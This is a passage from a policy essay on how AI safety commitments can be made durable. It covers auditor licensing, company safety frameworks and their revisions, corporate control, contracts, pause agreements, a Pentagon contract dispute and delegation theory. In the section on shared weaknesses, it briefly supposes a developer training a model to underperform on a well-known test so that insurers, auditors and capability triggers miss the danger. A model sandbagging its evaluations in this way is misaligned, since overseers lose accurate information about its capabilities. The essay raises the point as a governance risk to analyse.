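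Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. If the Under Secretary's post stayed empty, or its holder never licensed one, developers would never have to hire an IVO. A hostile administration could also threaten the license of an IVO that was too strict with a favored company.

Weil's plan would require less of officials for ordinary harms, who would only have to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. For catastrophes, it would require the same capable and independent public body that he doubts a government can create.

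The FRONTIER Act's simpler audit would hold up better if the licensing office were unstaffed. Large developers would have to hire a compliance auditor within a year of the law's passage and publish a summary of the findings, whether or not anyone had licensed an independent verification organization (IVO). But that auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own safety framework.

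## Do companies' own promises and contracts bind them?

In a safety framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. No statute required the companies to do this, and a company can usually change its own framework.

### What the frameworks promise

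The table compares how three versions of these frameworks treat a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The first column comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training | The model could give novices meaningful help in making a known threat | The model could give people with few resources substantial help in causing mass casualties |
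| Response | Filters on dangerous answers, exemptions only for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | A written argument before release that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy | Senior executives, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance councils |

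In all three companies, insiders judge whether a model has crossed the line and whether the safeguards are good enough.

Companies have both removed risks from their safety frameworks and added new ones. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the risks its framework tracks. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

Both companies also tied their promises to what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first announce the change, and its safeguards must stay stricter than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

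### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Under its first, stricter policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was well short of the danger threshold or the required safeguards were ready.

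Anthropic removed that promise in a complete rewrite in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence.

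The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay a model in two situations, both of which concern models powerful enough to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safeguards before going ahead.

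Neither commitment applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic would also judge the evidence about its competitors, often with little information.

Other parts of the policy became stronger. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that elects most of the board) must approve. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers.

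Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change to the policy, and the board must approve it after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it could loosen a rule and rely on the looser version the same day. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that level to a model. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from users who got past the filters, which doesn't require stealing the model.

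Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. It now counts the threshold as met if, among other conditions, AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate or it expects them to. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had said a day earlier that its newest model did not meet the threshold, and that both statements can be true.

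Meeting the threshold required little of Anthropic by itself. The company must now get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model if the public version omits important information. It doesn't have to stop anything unless one of the two situations above arises.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy allows such a pause but doesn't clearly require one. The policy's July version was still current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), so the company had not written the pause into it and can end the pause whenever it likes. Pausing general release also doesn't stop a developer from training models or using them internally, which is where automated AI research would happen.

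### Do companies keep these promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure. The researchers used only public evidence, so the scores mainly reflect what outsiders can verify, and a company that kept its good security secret would have scored badly.

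Companies have also reported their own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic admitted several under its first policy, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

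Less binding goals can still lead to results. Anthropic aimed, by January 1, 2027, to be at least as good at finding ways past its own biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October, based on its own assessment.

### Who controls Anthropic?

A company's structure can make its promises harder to abandon by giving power to people who don't profit from abandoning them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October filing to go public, describes two special shares that divide control of the company.

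Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October they included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and one of the five seats was empty, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

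The other special share goes to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Issuing more stock can't dilute it, and the founders keep these votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share is voted the way the public shareholders vote. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

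Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety, but they also can't make its founders more careful.

The trust's power is also less direct than its majority suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It therefore acts mainly by choosing directors. The safety policy also requires its approval for some risk reports, but the board can amend that policy after only consulting the trust.

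Empty seats weaken the trust further. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board, the same number as the directors chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026).

From the beginning, the trust's design let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz reads the structure in the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

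If the directors ignored the public benefit, almost nobody could sue. Delaware law lets shareholders enforce the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Even if shareholders sue, a court will normally accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. People whom the company endangers have no claim under this law. Anthropic itself and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, but they may also gain the most if the trust does nothing.

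### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed state officials' cooperation to restructure. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and can appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained promises from OpenAI in return for not opposing its restructuring. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop a model's release. The committee's chair can't also be a director of the corporation, but most of the foundation's directors sat on both boards when the agreement took effect, so they would have to restrain a company they also ran.

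Two state attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's undertakings, whereas Anthropic's trust has no outside enforcer. Attorneys general traditionally supervise charities because a charity has no owners to complain. A member of the public who thought the foundation had neglected safety would generally have to persuade one of the two to act. Both are elected, and either could agree to looser terms. One critic told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because its structure made going public difficult.

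### When a broken promise breaks the law

A public promise can become enforceable if breaking it deceives somebody. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. Internet companies once wrote privacy policies voluntarily, and the FTC treated breaking them as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the settlement.

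A safety framework is harder to enforce this way. Customers may never have read it, and a company that writes "we aim to" promises little. A company that openly changes its policy before acting differently probably hasn't deceived anyone. Enforcement also depends on officials, and after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners, though state attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws.

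California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with some of these problems. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. They must publish and explain any significant change within 30 days. The law also bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires reports of serious safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes related laws in New York and Illinois, and calls required transparency the right way to start regulating such a fast-changing technology.

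California's SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary promises legally binding, but the developer still decides what to promise. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so the state can't necessarily penalize the company for departing from its better-known safety policy.

Vague wording can also lead to disputes over what a company promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act alone for long periods.

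Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the limit applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A developer might worry more about the bad publicity from a violation than about the fine.

Securities law can involve far larger sums. When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue over an important false statement in its registration documents without proving that the company intended to mislead them. For later statements, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle federal charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

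These laws compensate people for a fall in the share price, so investors would have no loss to claim if a dangerous decision made money. A company can also protect itself by warning investors frankly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made clear in its October filing that it won't slow the pace of AI development on its own. An investor who read that could hardly complain later that the company hadn't slowed down.

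Published promises can also help injured people in negligence cases. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm that working radios would have warned the tugs about. Most tugs had no such radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless. *Catastrophic Liability* uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, since courts can treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

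If most frontier developers promise to run a certain test, a company that skips it will have trouble calling the test impractical. A developer that breaks its own framework also gives anyone suing it useful evidence, although in most states this alone doesn't prove negligence. But a company's lawyers may respond by making its promises less specific.

### What a contract adds

In American law, a promise normally becomes a contract only if each side gives the other something in return, which lawyers call consideration. When a developer publishes a safety policy, the public gives nothing in return, so there is usually no contract.

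Suppose a bank pays for access to a model, and in return the developer agrees to test every new version for hacking abilities. The bank can sue if the developer skips the tests. If someone later uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital can't sue under the contract unless the bank and the developer intended to give it that right. Most commercial contracts expressly exclude such rights for third parties.

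The bank's damages would also be small. Contract damages normally cover the customer's own loss, and an untested model may work well for the bank. In the earlier example, skipping the precaution saves an uninsured developer a net $0.3 billion a year under strict liability. If 100 customers had contracts requiring the precaution and each could prove a loss of $1 million, the developer would owe them $0.1 billion in total, which is less than it would save.

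The contracts could set the damages in advance. But if customers discovered only half of all breaches, total damages would have to exceed $0.6 billion. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far larger than the customer's likely loss because they regard it as a penalty. A court could instead order the developer to run the tests, but judges usually prefer to award money.

Both sides can agree to weaken even a strong contract. For example, a developer could offer a bank a discount for dropping a testing requirement, and the people the tests protect would have no say.

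Companies can make a contract more binding by giving an outsider the right to enforce it and to veto changes. Something similar worked in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Government inspection had failed, so more than 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement with trade unions. The agreement funded independent inspections of about 1,600 factories and required the brands to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand paid $2.3 million to settle a case.

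The unions represented the workers in danger and had reason to keep monitoring compliance. No organization represents everyone whom a frontier model might harm, though a safety nonprofit could sign an agreement on their behalf. The agreement in Bangladesh also depended on the state tolerating it. The country's courts and government pressed the inspectors to leave, and in 2020 a local body partly controlled by factory owners took over their work.

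### Customers, cloud providers, lenders and investors

Companies that do business with an AI developer can demand safety terms without waiting for a legislature. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard already require merchants that accept their cards to follow the networks' security standard. This works because few merchants can do without cards and the networks bear some of the cost of fraud. An AI developer's customer has less power and would mainly ask for protection against harm to itself.

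Cloud providers have more power because a developer can't quickly replace the computers it uses to train and run models. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, for breaking Amazon's rules on violent content. Parler went offline, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. A cloud contract could require a developer to pass an outside audit before a large training run. But Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic as well as supply it, so they would lose money by cutting it off, and Google might be accused of sabotaging a competitor.

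Lenders often include conditions in their loans, such as limits on further borrowing, and can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks them. Some loans also raise the interest rate, usually by a small fraction of a percentage point, if the company misses an environmental target. If a developer borrowed $10 billion and a failed safety audit raised the rate by 0.25 percentage points, the failure would cost it $25 million a year. In the worked example, the rate would have to rise by more than three percentage points for the developer to buy the precaution.

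Investors can ask for safety terms when a company needs their money, but they gain from growth and bear only part of the harm. They may also lack voting power. Amazon and Google, for example, mainly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg.

### Agreeing to pause together

Many developers say they would slow down if their competitors did. A contract seems well suited to arranging this. Two companies could each promise to delay their next model for six months and agree to pay if they broke the promise, so neither would have to fear losing customers to the other.

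However, an agreement to pause would also be an agreement between competitors to keep a product off the market, which American antitrust law normally forbids. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings, because the argument amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a developer could abandon the pause and then argue that the agreement had never been valid.

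The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan. That assurance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration can withdraw it. A statutory exemption or a law that slows every developer equally would be safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

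Without such a law, each company can publish what it would do if others acted in a certain way, as Anthropic does in its policy. Independent decisions are generally legal even when they have the same effect as an agreement. But plaintiffs could cite coordinated announcements as evidence of a secret deal. Nobody could sue a company for dropping its published plan, either.

Each company would also need to know whether the others had paused. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', without waiting for competitors to do the same. If every developer gave them this access, evaluators could confirm that a training run had stopped without revealing trade secrets to rivals.

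### When the customer is the government

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to seek contracts that allowed any lawful use of AI, and officials pressed Anthropic to drop both limits.

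The department argued that elected leaders and the law, not a private supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible. Both positions have some merit, because voters can't remove a company's executives, but a limit doesn't restrain the government if the government can delete it at will.

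Like any customer who disliked the terms, the Defense Department could hire another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the talks' collapse. But the government also had powers that no private customer has. Officials had threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate by using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The designation would keep defense contractors from using Claude in their military work, so Anthropic could lose business with companies that had no objection to its terms.

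Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case.

The contract gave Anthropic little protection. The government can usually end a federal contract at any time for its own convenience, and the supplier then recovers its costs but not its expected profits. Anthropic had to rely instead on the First Amendment and on Congress's limits on the government's power to exclude suppliers.

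## Does moving the dependence elsewhere gain anything?

Instead of relying on an official who might give in to pressure, each of these measures relies on another party to stand firm, such as a court, an insurer or a private board. Bennett McCallum's objection to independent central banks applies here too. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argued that arrangements between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the commitment problem, because the government can undo them.

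Perino (2008) points out in *How Delegation Improves Commitment* that a government that can't commit itself to a policy can't commit itself to delegating the policy either, while one that can commit itself to delegating could use the same method to commit itself to the policy without a delegate. Likewise, a Congress that would exempt a popular AI model from a safety rule could also cap developers' liability, waive their insurance requirements or abolish their regulator.

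In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* (1996), McCallum argued that promises can work because thoughtful central bankers know they can't keep surprising people, and so choose not to try. An AI official could similarly see that waiving a rule once would lead every developer to expect more waivers. But central bankers face the same choice many times a year and can watch inflation to judge their decisions. An AI official might face only a few big decisions and leave before the consequences appear.

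### What if reversal is costly?

Defenders of delegation usually reply that abolishing an institution costs more than breaking a promise. The economist Henrik Jensen tested this reply in a 1997 model, which Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out. The government announces a penalty that the central banker will suffer for causing inflation. Workers and employers then set wages. The government can still change the penalty before the banker acts, but pays a cost that rises with the square of the change. If they play this game once, the result is:

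*inflation = B / (1 + cΛ²)*

Here *B* is inflation without delegation, and *c* is the weight the government gives to the cost of changing the penalty. *Λ* is a number above 1 that grows with the effect of surprise inflation on output and the value society places on output. If *B* is 4% and *Λ* is 2, inflation is 2% when *c* is 0.25, 0.8% when *c* is 1, and about 0.1% when *c* is 10. Inflation reaches zero only if the cost is infinite.

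McCallum is therefore right that the problem remains, but 0.8% inflation is much better than 4%. Some inflation remains because a cost that rises with the square of the change is close to zero for very small changes, so the government always weakens the penalty a little. Governments often weaken agencies in the same way, by leaving a seat empty or trimming a budget. Rotondi points out that one could instead assume a mostly fixed cost, as Susanne Lohmann did in 1992. A government would then change the penalty only if it stood to gain a lot. A safety law is closer to this case if any change requires a public vote than if a department can adjust it quietly.

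Jensen's other result is worse for delegation. Suppose the game repeats and a government that breaks its promise loses the public's trust for one period. With the numbers above and no delegation, a government will keep inflation at zero if it cares about the next period at least 50% as much as the current one. With delegation and *c* equal to 1, it has to care at least 83% as much, because losing the public's trust leads to only 0.8% inflation instead of 4%, which gives the government less reason to keep its promise. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, concludes that costly reversal improves bad outcomes but makes the best policy less credible. Something similar could happen in AI if legislators neglected a regulator because they expected lawsuits and insurers to limit the damage.

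Later economists disputed this result. Rotondi assumes the central banker can build a reputation separate from the government's, and finds that the cost of reversal then has to be fairly high but not infinite. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* finds that suitable announcements about the banker's incentives can produce zero inflation even when people care too little about the future for the government to achieve it alone.

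In Perino's model, writing a promise into law has a cost, and undoing it costs the same again. If the government knows the best policy in advance, delegation adds nothing, as McCallum said. But if the best policy depends on facts that emerge later, a delegate can adjust to them, which makes the arrangement more valuable and gives the government reason to protect it more strongly. This supports giving AI decisions to a body that can adapt, since nobody knows which safeguards will matter in 2029. Perino assumes, though, that the delegate doesn't share the government's temptation to break the promise.

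### Five reasons a delegation might last

Rogoff pointed out that reversal takes time. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, add that it only has to be costly until existing wage contracts expire. An AI developer's choice between complying and lobbying depends on whether changing the law would take longer than complying with it. A developer that can fix its safeguards in two months will probably do so if Congress would need eight to change the rule. But if nobody knows how to fix them, the developer has every reason to lobby, however slow Congress is.

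People may also notice a reversal more easily than a bad decision. Outsiders often can't tell whether an official approved a model for good reasons, but anyone can read a repeal bill. Rotondi describes models in which delegation works because the public can see the terms on which the government delegated policy, even though it can't fully monitor the policy itself. Jensen objected that these models simply assume the terms are public. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff likewise pointed out that a government could secretly compensate a central banker for causing inflation. Governments can also undo a delegation inconspicuously, as two presidents did by never nominating anyone to Medicare's cost-control board.

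A reversal may need the agreement of people who disagree with one another. Keefer and Stasavage (2002) argue in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments* that central bank independence works best in countries with several veto players, political actors who can each block a change. Their later paper, *The limits of delegation*, adds that the effect depends partly on which of these actors controls the agenda. Repealing an American insurance mandate would normally take the House, the Senate and the president. After *Slaughter*, a president can replace the head of most agencies without anyone's agreement. Veto players therefore protect a statute much better than they protect the people who carry it out. They also make the statute harder to pass, and harder to update when its thresholds go out of date.

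Some arrangements create groups who defend them. No special legal barrier protects Social Security, the US public pension program, from repeal. But *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) explains that the program gave its supporters the means and motive to resist attacks. President Franklin Roosevelt designed it with this in mind. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) says that people also put effort into learning to work within an arrangement, and would lose the benefit of that effort if the arrangement ended.

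The same process can weaken a measure. Levinson notes that limits on lawsuits reduce trial lawyers' income, which leaves them less able to fight further limits. An AI insurance or auditing mandate would create companies that profit from it, and developers that had already paid to comply might not want their rivals excused. However, auditors could keep earning fees even if the audits were lax, so defending their income doesn't require them to defend strict audits.

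Finally, delegation gives the decision to someone with different incentives until the government takes it back. Levinson says this works only if the delegate still wants what the original legislators wanted and keeps the power to act on it. A judge usually gains nothing from a model's release, and an insurer can lose its own money. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has weaker reasons to be strict. The head of a federal agency may want strict rules but lose the job for enforcing them.

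These replies show that McCallum's objection is strongest against an agency that a president can disable alone and quietly. It is weaker against liability, which survives unless legislators or judges openly restrict it.

### Can one legislature bind the next?

Congress might try to protect an AI safety law by requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal it, but that probably wouldn't work. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) explains that the Supreme Court treats it as a constitutional axiom that one legislature can't bind its successors. Posner and Vermeule think the axiom has no good justification. They would let legislatures bind their successors because this would make promises to lenders, companies and other countries more credible.

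Posner and Vermeule use the example of a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. A later majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first, unless repealing it also took a two-thirds vote. The majority could also leave the ban in place and order the police to ignore cyclists. Posner and Vermeule reply that lawyers have to recognize evasion in every area of law. But a government could easily leave an AI safety rule on the books and tell officials to concentrate on something else.

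A legislature can, however, make it expensive for its successors to change course. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. Congress had been free to change the rule, but taxpayers had to pay for the change. The government could sign similar contracts with insurers that raise money to cover frontier AI, but taxpayers would then owe private companies money whenever voters changed their minds.

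Congress has also bound itself by changing what it votes on. Members knew that the country had too many military bases, but each wanted to save the ones in their own district or state. So from 1988 Congress let commissions draw up lists of bases to close, which it could reject only as a whole, and it never rejected a list. Most members had no base on the list, so they had little reason to help those who did. Posner and Vermeule class this with the Gramm-Rudman budget law as weak entrenchment, because an ordinary majority could have repealed either one. But Gramm-Rudman's cuts threatened nearly every member's favorite programs at once, and Congress abandoned the cuts.

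Levinson argues that legal barriers to repeal are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a commitment last. A constitution can't enforce itself, so it restrains powerful people only while enough of them keep accepting it. He suggests that decision-making bodies often outlast individual policies because they make many decisions that nobody can fully predict. For example, a divided university department may accept an appointments committee because each faction expects to win some of the time. Josh Chafetz replies that Levinson pays too little attention to morality, since people may also feel obliged to accept what their community decides.

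An AI regulator that only blocked models would give developers few benefits to offset their losses. It might attract more support if it also gave them things they wanted, such as a single national standard or quick approval for safe models.

Ordinary government agencies are often closed, partly for political reasons. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traced every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014, found that an agency was considerably more likely to be terminated if the current government's ideological opponents had appointed its head. Both findings suggest that opponents of an AI regulator would try to close it when they took power, though neither shows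 that protecting an agency is useless.

### The measures compared

The table applies the four questions to each measure in its usual American form.

| Measure | What must government do once? | What must it keep doing? | What must it refrain from doing? | Who can undo it, and at what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Almost nothing, since tort law already exists | Run courts that can decide cases and collect damages | Granting immunity or capping damages | Congress or a state legislature. Trial lawyers would object, but most future victims wouldn't know to |
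| Compulsory insurance | Require it and define what it must cover | Check coverage and insurers' finances | Lowering the minimum, or making insurers charge everyone the same | The legislature. Insurers would lose customers |
| Self-executing trigger | Choose a test, a threshold and a consequence | Measure honestly and update the test | Postponing the consequence | Congress. The cost is low once the trigger threatens several popular models |
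| Sunset clause | Set an end date | Renew or replace the law in time | Renewing it without review | Congress, by removing the date. This is easy if the law has become popular |
| Independent regulator | Create an agency with protected leaders and income | Fill its posts and defend its budget | Dismissing leaders for their decisions | The president alone, if the agency makes and enforces rules |
| Self-regulatory organization | Make membership compulsory and allow cooperation on safety | Approve rules and hear appeals | Blocking strict rules or strict governors | Congress, perhaps against developers' wishes. A hostile supervisor could weaken it more cheaply |
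| Independent verification organizations | Set up a licensing system | License auditors and check their work | Threatening auditors for being strict | Congress, or a licensing office that never licenses anyone |
| Company promises and structure | Nothing, or require companies to keep their promises | Enforce laws against deception | Pressing companies to weaken their promises | Usually the company, at the cost of bad publicity |
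| Contracts | Nothing new | Enforce them in court | Punishing companies for their terms | The parties, whenever they agree to |

Liability requires the least from government. A sunset clause is the only measure here that ends a safety rule if the government does nothing. A self-regulatory organization, licensed auditors and an independent regulator all depend on appointments that a president controls or can influence.

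### When a second measure helps

If every measure is unreliable, using several seems sensible. How much this helps depends on whether they fail for the same reason.

Suppose two measures could each prevent an accident, but each fails half the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Now suppose that a single cause, such as a new federal law, disables both with probability 0.4, and that otherwise each fails one time in six. Each measure still fails half the time:

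*0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5*

But the chance that both fail is much higher:

*0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.42*

| What is in place | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| One measure | 50% |
| Two measures that fail for unrelated reasons | 25% |
| Two measures with a shared cause of failure | 42% |
| Those two, plus a third with the same weakness | 40% |
| Those two, plus a third that fails 80% of the time for unrelated reasons | 33% |

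A third measure that shared the weakness could reduce the chance of total failure only to 40%, even if it were otherwise perfect. A measure that works only one time in five would reduce it further if it failed for different reasons. Someone choosing between proposals should therefore ask what could disable each one, as well as how well it works by itself.

Congress could cause many of the American proposals to fail together. One broad preemption law could remove state liability claims, insurance requirements and transparency rules. The FRONTIER Act provides for both kinds of audit, the duty to report imminent danger and the power to suspend models, so repealing it would end them all.

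These proposals also share a dependence on the executive branch, which is another weakness. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license auditors, adjust the compute threshold and decide whether to suspend a model. Thomas also proposes a self-regulatory organization, with a supervisor built from one of the department's offices. *Governing AI Without Agencies* suggests that federal purchasing could reinforce industry standards without a new regulator. Congress wouldn't need to act, but the plan would still rely on the executive branch, whose AI policy, according to the article, varies from one administration to the next.

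Liability, insurance and contracts all depend on courts to enforce them. A Supreme Court ruling can also affect several measures at once. *Slaughter* made it harder to protect a new AI regulator, and it gave presidents more control over the Federal Trade Commission, which can punish companies for deceptive safety promises.

Insurers, auditors, self-regulatory organizations and capability triggers would all depend heavily on information from tests of the same few models, which is their least obvious shared weakness. If a developer trained a model to do badly on a well-known test, the insurer might undercharge, the auditor might approve the safeguards and the trigger might not fire. Such shared mistakes would be less likely if the institutions used different tests, kept some of them secret, and heard about failures from employees and victims as well as developers.

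Combining measures from different places reduces these risks. A lawsuit in a state court, an insurer outside the United States and a European safety law wouldn't all disappear because Congress repealed one bill. But they aren't completely independent, since American developers could lobby against all three.

### Measures that need one another

The calculation above assumes that either measure can work without the other, but many can't. Compulsory liability insurance, for example, can't make up for a law that gives developers immunity. If both measures have to work, and each works half the time independently of the other, the combination works only 25% of the time. A shared cause of failure raises the odds in this case. With the earlier numbers, both work 42% of the time because their failures tend to happen together.

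Other combinations are helpful but not essential. Liability deters more when insurance backs it, and an insurer could require a developer to follow the developer's own safety framework as a condition of coverage.

Most of these measures also need someone outside the developer who can test a model and understand the result. A capable public regulator could do this for courts, insurers and auditors at once.

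### The case for building a regulator instead

Advocates of a capable regulator can argue that substitutes are a poor use of limited political effort. Congress passes few AI laws, and a compulsory insurance scheme or self-regulatory organization would need a long, contested bill. If legislators can pass only one major AI law in the next few years, they might do better to use it to hire engineers and give them authority to inspect models. Substitutes could also reduce pressure for a regulator by letting politicians say the market is already dealing with the problem.

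The argument is strongest for catastrophes. Weil, who wants insurers to do much of the checking, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and says an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. No private insurer could pay that. If such catastrophes are the main reason to regulate frontier AI, the government would still have to build expertise even if insurers handled the easier risks.

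Suppose a regulator fails half the time. Improving it so that it fails only 40% of the time would reduce the danger as much as adding a separate measure that works one time in five:

*0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4*

If the substitute needs the regulator's staff or data, it adds nothing when the regulator fails.

But improving the regulator may be harder than adding the separate measure. Congress can pay for good engineers, but after *Slaughter* it probably can't stop a president from replacing their boss. Greater expertise wouldn't stop a president from using the regulator to punish a company. A well-designed agency would also take years to build, while frontier models change every few months.

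Some substitutes also don't take effort away from establishing a regulator. Courts already hear injury claims, so preserving liability mainly requires legislators not to grant immunity. There is less reason to prioritize an insurance mandate or a self-regulatory organization, because Congress would have to create much of the same supervision that a regulator needs.

Testing expertise is the best candidate for early investment because it would be useful under almost any of these systems, and because an agency that only tests models might keep its independence even after *Slaughter*. To keep that agency from becoming another weakness the systems share, Congress could also pay universities and independent laboratories to repeat its tests and let them publish the results without the agency's permission.
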